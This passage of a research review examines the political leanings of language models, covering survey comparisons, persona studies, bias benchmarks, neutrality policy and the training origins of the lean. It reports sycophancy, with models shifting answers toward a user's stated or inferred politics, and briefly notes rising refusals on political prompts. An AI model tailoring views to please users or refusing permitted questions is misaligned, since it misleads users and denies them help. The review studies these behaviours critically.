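The models answered only in English, while most of the people surveyed answered in other languages. Wightman and colleagues cite evidence that the survey measures similar concepts across Europe, but this evidence doesn't show how a model would answer in Bulgarian. In Barmettler's Swiss referendum test, GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same answers in four languages, while Mistral Large did so on only half the votes. The size of the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria could therefore depend on the language of the prompt, at least for some models.

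The religion result may depend heavily on questions about gender and same-sex couples, which made up 11 of the original 47. Most models refused to answer these questions or supported equality. Wightman and colleagues suggest that religious respondents scored lower because more of them hold traditional views on these subjects. They also suggest that the same questions may explain why women scored higher than men.

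As a rough calculation, if ten of about 40 equally weighted questions produced the whole gap between Protestants and Muslims, the two groups' scores would have to differ by about 0.2 on each of the ten, which is a full step on a five-option scale. A difference that large is plausible for adoption by gay couples but less so for equal pay, so these questions could produce much of the gap but probably not all of it. The researchers did not include religion itself as a survey topic, so the result does not show that models reject religious belief.

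### Are models closer to the young?

The earlier study by Liu and colleagues found a lean towards younger people, but the European study found no general lean of this kind. Liu and colleagues tested six models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, on the World Values Survey. For each of 13 categories of values, they condensed the answers of the model and of six age groups into positions described by three numbers. They ranked the age groups by their distance from the model.

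In the United States and China, younger groups were closer to the models in most categories, with exceptions such as happiness and well-being. The pattern was less clear in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and Liu and colleagues left the reason for later research.

Ranks show the order of the age groups but not how far apart they are. If the distances from youngest to oldest were 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.04 and 1.05, the ranks would still run perfectly from one to six. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the trends could be due to chance, using a lenient threshold of 10%. They found a significant trend, in either direction, in 46 of the 78 combinations of model and category. This is many more than chance would produce, but the other 32 showed no clear lean.

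On average, the ten models in the European study matched the youngest and oldest respondents least well. Wightman and colleagues call this a U-shape, but it comes from averaging models with different age patterns. If one model matches the young poorly and another matches the old poorly, their average is low at both ends even though neither model has that pattern. How well a model matches young or old Europeans therefore depends mainly on the model.

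The studies' findings are compatible if the lean towards the young varies by model or country. Older models may have shared a lean that newer ones lack, or the lean may be stronger in the United States and China than in Europe. The American evidence is also inconsistent, since the age gap that Santurkar and colleagues measured for their newest model depended on the order of the answer options.

The mix of questions could also matter. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that in the European Social Survey, older people place more weight on tradition, conformity and security, while younger people place more on pleasure and excitement. A model whose answers support gay rights but not risk-taking would resemble younger people on one set of questions and older people on the other. Liu and colleagues analysed each category separately, whereas the European score averages all the questions. Researchers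 could test these explanations by giving the same recent models both surveys and scoring them both ways, one country at a time.

### Asking a model to imitate a group

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, used persona prompts to test how well models can reproduce a group's values. They took World Values Survey data from 2,012 people in Singapore and asked models to give the most common answer of groups such as Chinese Buddhists or Malays aged 35 to 44.

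GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time, and seven smaller open models averaged 45%. The open models were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. They averaged 49% for Chinese personas aged 16 to 24, compared with 38% for Malay personas aged 35 to 44. They also averaged 49% for Chinese Protestants, compared with 44% for Malay Muslims.

Further training on survey answers raised the open models' average accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on combinations of traits that were not in the training data. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to combine traits, such as an ethnicity and a religion. But the training and the test used the same 214 questions, and on 49 of these every group had the same most common answer. A model could therefore have improved a good deal just by learning how Singaporeans in general answer each question. After the training,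 the models' accuracy differed less between groups, but how far off their answers were differed more.

Models do worse at predicting individuals' answers. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, gave three models the profiles of 100 people from the World Values Survey and asked 16 questions about gender, politics and religion. The models were only slightly more accurate than random guessing. On half of the questions, the arguments they generated took the same side whatever the person's sex, education or religion. For example, they always supported video surveillance in public places.

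Some of these errors are unavoidable, because people with the same profile often disagree. But a model that predicts the same side for everyone is not using the profile. In *Value Portrait*, GPT-4o's personas similarly failed to reproduce the steady changes in values from younger to older Europeans.

Persona studies differ on which ages models imitate best. In Singapore, models imitated young people better. In *Emulating Public Opinion*, González-Bustamante (2025) found that synthetic answers to a Chilean survey were most accurate for people aged 45 to 59. In *SocioBench* (2025), which uses international survey data, age made little difference. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about citizenship was 44% for people aged 18 to 25 and 46% for those over 65, a gap much smaller than the variation within each age group.

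### Evidence from Asia, Africa and Latin America

Most studies in these regions compare models with a whole country or test how well they imitate people. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta and colleagues, 2026) used Pew Research Center surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories to measure models' representativeness, using OpinionQA's formula. GPT-4o mini scored 0.95 on questions that did not mention religion and 0.90 on those that did. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same gap. Asking in the local language brought three open models closer to public opinion by one measure, but a second measure hardly changed.

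Shankar and colleagues conclude that models represent religious minorities especially poorly. Their evidence is a stereotype test, not a comparison of models' answers with each minority's survey answers. They had GPT-4o mini choose the more plausible of a positive and a negative scenario about Indian religious groups, then converted its choices into chess-style ratings. The negative scenarios rated higher for Shia Muslims (by 29 points), Sunni Muslims (23) and Jains (17), while the positive ones rated higher for Hindus (by 13).

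The positive scenarios also rated higher for Sikhs and Christians, who are minorities in India too, so the model did not simply favour the majority. The differences are modest. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 29-point lead means winning about 54% of the time.

Another Indian study, *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), found that model-written stories about rituals in four Indian states overrepresented Hindus relative to the population. In three of the states, the overrepresentation remained strong even when the prompt asked for diversity. This is a separate measure from whose values a model's answers resemble, since a model could overrepresent Hindus in stories and still answer questions about values much as Indian Muslims do.

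*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) gave four older models, including GPT-3.5, the profiles of 303 Egyptians and 303 Americans with matching sex, age, class, education and marital status. On 30 World Values Survey questions, the models scored an average of 47% for agreement with the Egyptians' answers and 59% with the Americans', with partial credit for near misses. Because the profiles matched, differences in these traits cannot explain the gap.

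The models were also more accurate for men, older people, the better educated and the higher social classes. This resembles the European pattern for education and class, but not for gender. But AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged these results over Egypt and the United States, so the American half of the sample could have produced most of the pattern. GPT-3.5's answers were about three points closer to the Egyptians' when it was asked in Arabic instead of English, while those of Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English text, were about three points further away.

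Of these studies, only Liu and colleagues' compares models' default answers with those of social groups within African countries, and it compares only age groups. Wightman and colleagues suggest extending their own analysis to Africa and Latin America using two regional opinion surveys, the Afrobarometer and the Latinobarómetro.

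## Does the lean change with the user and the task?

Nearly all the results so far come from default answers, but real users reveal a lot about themselves, and ChatGPT can store these details between conversations. A sycophantic model adjusts its answers to match what the user seems to believe or want. Sycophancy could also distort the tests, since the researcher giving the questionnaire is a user too. Survey researchers have long known that people also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking, which is called the interviewer effect.

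### The same question from a Democrat and a Republican

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested how models' answers to political questions varied when only the description of the person asking changed. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered three questionnaires: the political compass test, a 25-item political quiz from the Pew Research Center, and 1,540 questions from the Pew polls behind OpinionQA. For each poll question, the researchers checked whether the model's answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents. With no description of the asker, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires.

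The researchers then repeated the compass, the quiz and the 500 poll questions that divide the parties most, adding a sentence before each question. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another replaced the label with "progressive Democrat". Other versions introduced the user as a university researcher auditing AI, or as a researcher at a progressive or conservative think tank. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

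| Who is asking | Poll questions answered more like Democrats | Questions on which the asker supposedly wants the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| No description | 70–77% | 75% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The middle column gives the range across the six models. The last column comes from a follow-up on 30 questions, in which each model first had to guess which answer the asker wanted to hear and then give its own.

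DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 changed the most. When a Republican asked, they answered only 14% to 15% of the questions more like Democrats. GPT-4o was the only model that stayed left of centre on the compass. Three more runs of the main comparison gave nearly the same results, so random variation between answers does not explain the change.

### Is the default lean itself sycophancy?

The experiment bears on two claims. The first is that models adapt to users who state their politics. The second, which gives the paper its title, is that the default lean is itself partly an adaptation, because when users don't describe themselves, models answer as if the user were a researcher who would like a left-wing answer. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

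Even there, the wording is ambiguous. A model could treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a Republican, in which case it is role-playing on request and not adjusting its answer to please the user. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably accounts for part of the shift. Their think-tank versions are the best reply to the objection, because "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation" describes the user and gives the model no role to play. That introduction also moved answers to the right, though by less than the Republican label did.

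Törnberg and Schimmel base their claim about the default asker on the models' own guesses. Without a description of the asker, models predicted that the asker wanted the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican one 11%. When models were asked to describe the asker, 94% of their descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

But a model's prediction of the answer the asker wants may just reflect the answer it would have given anyway. Given no description of the asker, the models also rated the asker's ideology at 3.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Someone so close to the centre seems unlikely to want the Democratic answer to three questions in four.

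A small side experiment gives better evidence on whether the default lean is mostly deference to a left-leaning academic. If it were, the lean should shrink considerably when someone else asks. The researchers presented the asker as "an ordinary American", a student doing civics homework or a retiree filling in a postal survey. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the retiree moved the answers 0.032 further from the Democrats' answers and the ordinary American moved them 0.035 further, with GPT-5 accounting for about 70% of that second shift. The student made almost no difference, while the conservative Republican moved the answers by 0.469. Most of the default lean therefore remains when the asker is a plausible member of the public.

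### Why the progressive label changed so little

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the shift towards the Republican asker was eight times as large as the shift towards the Democratic one. Much of this difference could be a ceiling effect, because a model that already sides with Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions can move at most 30 percentage points further towards them, but 70 or more away. Going by the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive label produced a little over half of the largest possible shift in its direction and the conservative label about three-fifths, so by this measure the two labels were almost equally effective.

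The distance measure has a similar limit. Each model gave one answer per question, and a single answer cannot fully match a divided group, so a model that already agrees with most Democrats can get only slightly closer to them. The measure therefore almost guarantees a small leftward shift, and a ratio with such a small denominator is unstable. When the researchers averaged four runs and measured every shift by distance from Democrats, the average leftward shift was zero.

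They accept that a ceiling is a natural explanation, but argue that the pattern across models also points to accommodation. The models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the Republican, with a correlation of 0.80. They reason that a firmly left-wing model should have moved less.

Some correlation is expected because the shift is the difference between the default answers and the later ones, so the default position is part of both numbers. If three models start at 70%, 74% and 77%, and all end at 30% when a Republican asks, they fall by 40, 44 and 47 points. Start and shift are then perfectly correlated only because the models end in the same place. Even if the starting and finishing positions were unrelated but varied equally, the expected correlation between start and shift would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. A result of 0.80 is not much higher, and with only six models,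 its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.98.

The correlation therefore adds little, but the swing does not depend on it. A model that sides with Democrats on three-quarters of partisan questions by default, but on a minority of them when a Republican asks, has no single position for a test to measure. The default lean is real in that it appeared on three questionnaires and mostly held when other ordinary people were asking, but it is a poor guide to what a user who has mentioned voting Republican will read.

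### When ChatGPT has to infer the user's politics

Few people state their party before asking a question. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, would respond differently to users whose opinions suggested a party without naming it. They gave it four statements of opinion on guns, abortion, vaccination, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, matching either typical Republican or typical Democratic views. They put the statements in ChatGPT's custom instructions, which apply to every conversation, or got it to save them in its memory. They then asked eight questions in fresh chats.

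ChatGPT's advice on how to improve America differed sharply between the Republican and Democratic custom instructions. With the Republican ones, it recommended finishing border barriers, a merit-based immigration system and term limits for Congress. With the Democratic ones, it recommended automatic voter registration, more equal school funding and investment in clean energy. None of the four statements had mentioned immigration, so ChatGPT had apparently inferred the rest of a conservative outlook.

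ChatGPT's answers to other questions varied much less between users. The news stories and scientific developments it chose had no clear relation to the user's politics, and its accounts of the effects of climate change were nearly the same for everyone.

When ChatGPT had no information about the user, its answers were closest to those it gave with Democratic instructions. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured this with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across both. The average similarity was 0.32 with Democratic instructions and 0.26 with Republican ones. This fits the small effect of the progressive label on the questionnaires.

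The measure is crude, however. The two sets of answers for the Republican user, one from instructions and one from memory, had a similarity of 0.23, slightly below the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic answers. Because most questions were answered only once, the content of the recommendations is better evidence than the similarity scores.

Republican views were also harder to get into ChatGPT's memory. It saved "I support DEI programs" on the first attempt, but saved nothing from 20 messages opposing such programmes until the researchers explicitly told it to remember. This may be a quirk of the memory system, since support for legal abortion took eight messages to save.

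### Essays, poems and raps

Users often ask models to write something for them, and a model's slant can end up in text that other people read. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure this slant with realistic requests. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of conversations between users and models. Simple filters and a GPT-4 classifier reduced these to about 32,100 English messages on political matters. The researchers then grouped similar messages, discarded groups of spam and other unsuitable material, and drew one issue from each of the remaining 212 groups.

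About 8,700 of the political messages asked for help with writing. Annotators replaced the subject of each with a blank and removed any wording that favoured a side, but kept the spelling mistakes. This gave 3,916 different templates, including a request for "a very bad and chaotic rap". The researchers combined every template with all 212 issues, each in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". This produced 2,490,576 prompts.

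The researchers tested eight models from November 2024 on 1,000 of the templates, with five responses to each prompt. The models were GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the tested models, labelled the stance of every response. Judged against human labels, it often confused "only in favour" with "mostly in favour" but almost never mistook support for opposition.

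With neutral wording, each model took a single stance in at least half of its responses on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues. Its stance was neutral on 69 of these, including the ethics of abortion, and for or against on the other 111. Some of the one-sided cases are unobjectionable, such as domestic violence, on which few people want a balanced essay. But GPT-4o mini also almost always wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and of reducing carbon emissions, two issues that divide Americans.

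The eight models expressed very similar stances. On a scale from 0 (identical spreads of stances) to 1 (completely different ones), no pair differed by more than 0.02 on average. The main exceptions concerned China. Qwen often wrote neutrally about China's internet restrictions and favourably about its political system, while the other models were more negative.

Röttger and colleagues tested whether these stances were partisan by comparing them with the views of American voters on the website iSideWith, which covers 20 of the same issues. They scored both voters and model responses on each issue from −1 to +1 by subtracting the share opposed from the share in favour. Models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues. The average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

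On same-sex marriage, models scored between +0.91 and +0.95, close to Democratic voters and far from Republican voters, who scored −0.24. On the death penalty, Democratic voters were almost evenly divided (−0.04), but the models' answers were opposed to it (around −0.5). Models were more extreme than the voters of either party on half of the issues, so they do not quite write like Democrats.

The comparison relies on iSideWith's respondents, who are volunteers and may well be more partisan than other voters. It also covers only the 20 issues found in both sources, and a different 20 could give another result. Still, the difference between 0.3 and 0.8 is large, and it comes from open-ended writing that did not force the models to choose a side.

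Users can override much of the default lean. GPT-4o mini wrote consistently in favour on 167 of the 212 issues when given the favourable wording, and consistently against on 197 when given the unfavourable wording. Its texts often included a reservation the user had not requested. The more one-sided its default on an issue, the harder it was to get a text that argued only the other way. A user who wants an essay against emissions cuts will probably get one, but it may contain more qualifications than an essay in favour would.

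### Pressure to take a stand

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in longer exchanges, using 20 role-play scenarios such as a friend urging support for a "sanctuary city". Over four stages, the model had to weigh conflicting loyalties, name its non-negotiables before a deadline and justify what it had sacrificed. Three AI judges scored the political values in each response and how firmly the model committed to a stance.

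Average commitment was 3.1 out of 5 when models answered a direct political question and 4.5 under the pressure of the scenarios. The prompts partly explain the increase, because they asked models to name their non-negotiables, which is hard to do without taking a stand. The models' political lean barely changed. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the average movement between the opening and closing stages was less than one point.

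Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the difference from zero could be chance. Zero is probably the wrong baseline, though, because when Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced response, the judges scored it at +15.5. Against that baseline, Claude's 25 is a mild lean, and Grok's −8 is 23.5 points from balance. Any test that uses one model to grade another has the same problem, including the tests developers now run on their own models.

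### A federal reason to test for neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle requires models to be nonpartisan tools and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. It is unclear how this applies to an unintended lean. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations.

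The order doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark. In October 2025, Axios reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* that it was still unclear how companies could comply. In December, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, issued guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It lets agencies ask vendors for the results of bias tests, and gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the Department of Energy instructed its contracting staff in May in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026).

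In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves. A company that chooses the definition of neutrality has a large influence on its own score.

The order gave developers a commercial reason to publish such tests, but some of the work began earlier. Anthropic reports that it has trained its models on traits related to political even-handedness since early 2024 and has published assessments of political bias since February 2025, five months before the order.

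### OpenAI's test of objectivity

OpenAI considers a model neutral if its reasoning, coverage and facts stay the same however slanted the question is, even if its tone follows the user's. Its October 2025 test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A GPT-5 model grades each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for five forms of bias that OpenAI defined.

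The highest bias scores among earlier models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote did not score zero. Bias was slight on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

A model with a left-leaning default could produce both this result and the much larger shift for Republican askers, though the two may seem inconsistent. Suppose the model starts two points left of neutral. A liberal question moves it one point further left, to three points from neutral. A conservative question moves it three points to the right, which is a larger shift but leaves it one point from neutral.

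OpenAI also applied the test to real traffic and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations are not about politics. If, hypothetically, one response in 200 were political, up to 2% of political responses could show signs of bias under the same estimate.

Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that the test is less about objectivity than OpenAI suggests, and that its real aim is the one in his title. This fairly describes the penalty for amplifying a user's slant, but the test also penalises one-sided coverage and personal opinions.

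OpenAI's test leaves out web search, which seems to have caused Grok's preference for Republicans in the midterm study. The test varies the slant of the question, but OpenAI does not say whether it also varies what ChatGPT remembers about the user. An OpenAI model grades the responses by OpenAI's standards, so the test could miss a slant that the grader shares.

### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

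Anthropic defines neutrality as equal treatment of opposing viewpoints. Its November 2025 test checks for this with paired requests. Fortune (2025) discussed the test's publication in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These scores are not fully comparable because the Claude models ran with a system prompt that told them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. GPT-5 might have scored higher with a similar prompt.

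Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the pairs of responses and agreed with GPT-5, an alternative grader, on 92% of them. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The higher figure shows that the models grade consistently, but both can still make the same mistakes. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

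A thoroughly sycophantic model could score well on this test, because its equally glowing essays for the two sides would match. OpenAI's grader could penalise the same model for amplifying each user's slant. Anthropic separately records how often a response acknowledges the other side, and those scores were far lower: 46% for Opus 4.1, 35% for Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Grok 4.

A high score also does not rule out a lean in the model's own answers. A later version of Grok mostly picked Republicans in the midterm study. The test covers only single exchanges, mainly on American politics. It also gives every topic equal weight, so a strong slant on one important issue would hardly affect the total.

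Scores on different parts of the test can move in different directions in newer Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports 94.5% for even-handedness, down from 97.4% for Opus 4.6. The share of responses that included opposing perspectives rose from 43.9% to 47.0%, but refusals also rose, from 4.0% to 13.5%. A model that refuses both sides equally often is even-handed in a sense, but its refusals don't help users on either side.

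Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.8 still gave only the left-leaning side in 43% of its answers in the *Washington Post*'s 30-word test. The *Post* asked each question once, without taking a side, so its test measured one-sidedness that a comparison of paired requests can miss.

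## Where in training do the leanings come from?

Developers can measure a lean and train against it without knowing what produced it. The lean could come from the text a base model learns from, from the people who rate answers in post-training, or from training models to be truthful. Researchers can check the training text only where a developer has published it, so most of the direct evidence is about small open models, not the assistants most people use.

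### The balance of the training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the published training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets, excluding computer code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" including anything unrelated to politics.

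| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

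On average, 5.4% of the pre-training documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents took a side. The post-training data contains less political text, but that text is more one-sided.

The labels are imperfect. On news articles that human annotators had already classified, the two models recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so they may have undercounted left-leaning documents. About 95% of documents are neutral, and if the models wrongly assigned a side to 2% of those, these errors would make up about a third of the documents labelled political.

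As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 popular American news sites. In the three datasets that record web addresses, 80% to 86% of these documents came from left-leaning sites. But 74 of the 94 sites count as left-leaning, so the share would be 79% if every site contributed equally. The imbalance may therefore come mostly from the online news market rather than from how developers filtered the data. The check is also not fully independent, because it used documents that the two models had already labelled as left or right.

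### What the correlation can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models on eight policy issues, including welfare, environmental protection and limits on immigration. They scored each dataset as (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents supporting a policy and *O* the number opposing it. To score the models, they collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting-advice tests, varying the wording and the instructions.

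Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model's scores and those of its training data averaged 0.88. It was already 0.91 to 0.92 for the base version of OLMo 3 and 0.88 for Falcon 2. OLMo 3's correlation rose only slightly in post-training, to between 0.93 and 0.96. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between training data and model is largely in place by the end of pre-training, but accept that this does not prove the data caused the lean.

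The correlation is also less specific to a model's own training data than it appears. Support is the left-wing position on four of the issues and the right-wing position on the other four, so any left-leaning dataset will correlate with any left-leaning model. Going by the paper's document counts, a hypothetical model that took the left-wing side on all eight issues with equal force, scoring +1 on four and −1 on four, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb. That is higher than the correlation for Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb.

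The pre-training datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. The correlation is 0.997 between the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, and RefinedWeb, which Falcon 2 was trained on. Yet Pythia matches its data much less closely than Falcon 2 does, so something other than the text's political balance must explain the difference. A proper test would train two copies of one model on text that differed only in its political balance. Ceron and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

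### Why base models score near the centre

Base models mostly don't lean left on questionnaires, although they should if the training text makes models lean left. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, David Rozado of Otago Polytechnic gave 24 assistants and five base models 11 political orientation tests, ten times each, in December 2023 and January 2024. The tests were the political compass test, 8 Values, the Political Spectrum Quiz, the Political Coordinates Test, the Political Typology Quiz, the Ideologies Test, the World's Smallest Political Quiz, Eysenck's test, the Nolan Test, and the American and British versions of the iSideWith quiz.

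Most assistants scored left of centre on every test except the Nolan Test, where most scored as moderates for reasons Rozado could not explain. The base models, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, scored close to the centre. But so did random answers that he included for comparison, and on most tests the two sets of scores were hard to tell apart.

The base models may have failed to answer the questions. About 42% of their responses contained no valid answer, compared with 11% for the assistants. GPT-3.5 sorted the responses into the tests' answer options, and Rozado's own classifications matched GPT-3.5's 93% of the time for assistants but only 56% of the time for base models. If a base model would score −4 by always responding to the question, but does so only a quarter of the time and otherwise picks at random, the random answers will pull its average to −1. Rozado calls his base-model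 results inconclusive, which seems right.

The same problem affects OpinionQA's comparison of base and tuned models, and Faulborn and colleagues' finding that tuned models from three open families were to the left of their base versions. Those base versions averaged around zero, but Llama 2 7B came out moderately left with one introductory wording and strongly right with another.

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) tested models on their writing as well as on political orientation questionnaires. The models wrote policy recommendations and comments on 290 public figures. Rozado compared their vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, and had GPT-4o mini judge the viewpoint of the recommendations and the sentiment towards each figure. On all three measures, the base models leaned mildly left and the assistants further left, but on the questionnaires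 the same base models were again at the centre.

The vocabulary measure may be slightly biased. Rozado points out that phrases Democrats favour, such as "gun violence", could be more common in everyday language than those Republicans favour, such as "balanced budget". Still, the measure is better evidence about base models than a questionnaire they can't follow.

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured the perplexity of five base models and their tuned versions instead of asking them questions. Perplexity is low when a model predicts each next piece of a text well. They ranked five families of parties by how predictable their manifestos were in ten languages. A family that always came first would score 4, one that always came last would score 0, and equal treatment would give every family a 2.

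Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, conservatives above 2 with every model, socialist and other left parties around 2 or lower, and nationalists between 0.4 and 0.8. These scores show that the models are most familiar with the language of the large mainstream parties, not that they lean left.

The perplexities of base and tuned models on speeches from the European Parliament correlated at 0.99. Lerner and Yvon infer that pre-training sets the pattern and that tuning hardly affects it. This inference is convincing for predictability but less so for opinions, because vocabulary and style also determine how easy a speech is to predict. A model could start endorsing a party's policies without predicting that party's speeches any better.

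A base model can also be partisan without consistently leaning to one side. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base version completed "Medicare for All would" by predicting disaster for the American people, but it completed a sentence about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege". The tuned version described the Medicare proposal neutrally and listed arguments on both sides of the abortion question.

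Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may come from forced-choice questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the free-form writing of Llama 3.1 models for IssueBench also aligned with Democratic voters' views.

The evidence suggests that pre-training teaches a model to express many political views, more of them left-leaning, and that post-training makes it express one set of views much more consistently. It is less clear whether post-training also adds a lean of its own. Rozado raises the possibility that even politically neutral tuning could bring out a lean that the base model was too incoherent to show. But OLMo 3's post-training data is skewed by more than four to one, so its tuning was not neutral. The direction of the model's stances stayed the same from stage to stage, which could happen whether post-training added a lean or brought out an existing one.

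### What the raters can explain

In post-training, developers often use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a separate model whose scores determine what the assistant learns to produce. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that paid annotators usually make these choices, and that earlier research found their identity, beliefs and cultural background influence their labels. If answers that match an annotator's own assumptions seem more sensible, the annotator will choose them more often, even without intending any bias.

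In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that three published reward models, all trained on standard datasets of human preferences, scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones. They tested the models on 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, each pair containing one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

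In OpinionQA, OpenAI's tuned models resembled the company's raters, which also suggests that raters influence the leanings, but the resemblance was clear in only two of the four models. Raters cannot explain a lean that base models already have, and they are a weak explanation for why models from companies in different countries lean the same way on taxes or welfare.

Raters also follow instructions. Rozado suggests that the lean may be an unintended by-product of these instructions or of prevailing cultural norms, which a model could apply to politics as well as manners. For example, a company that tells raters to prefer inclusive, considerate answers might end up with a model that gives progressive answers on subjects the instructions didn't cover.

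He also suggests that ChatGPT's lean spread to other models when their developers used its answers as training examples, though he doubts that this explains the lean of all 24 assistants. To measure how much raters matter, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on ratings from politically different groups. If a model's answers resemble the views of its raters' demographic groups, that is a reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't show that the raters caused the resemblance.

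### Is part of the lean a by-product of accuracy?

Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models without human preferences. They taught Pythia models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to draw out false answers, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that language models had generated. Of the 12 resulting reward models, 11 still gave left-leaning statements higher scores.

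They had already removed the little political content they found, about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. They also checked whether style caused the lean. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both contained the word "not" more often, a reward model could learn to score both lower. A very simple model that uses only short runs of words reproduced the lean on the generated facts but not reliably on the other three datasets. Style may therefore explain part of the result, but probably not most of it.

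Some of the lean may come from accuracy. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that training text reflects an academic or expert consensus that agrees with progressive views on various issues. A model that correctly reports that human activity is warming the climate may look left-wing on a questionnaire in a country where the right disputes it, and removing that kind of lean would make the model less accurate.

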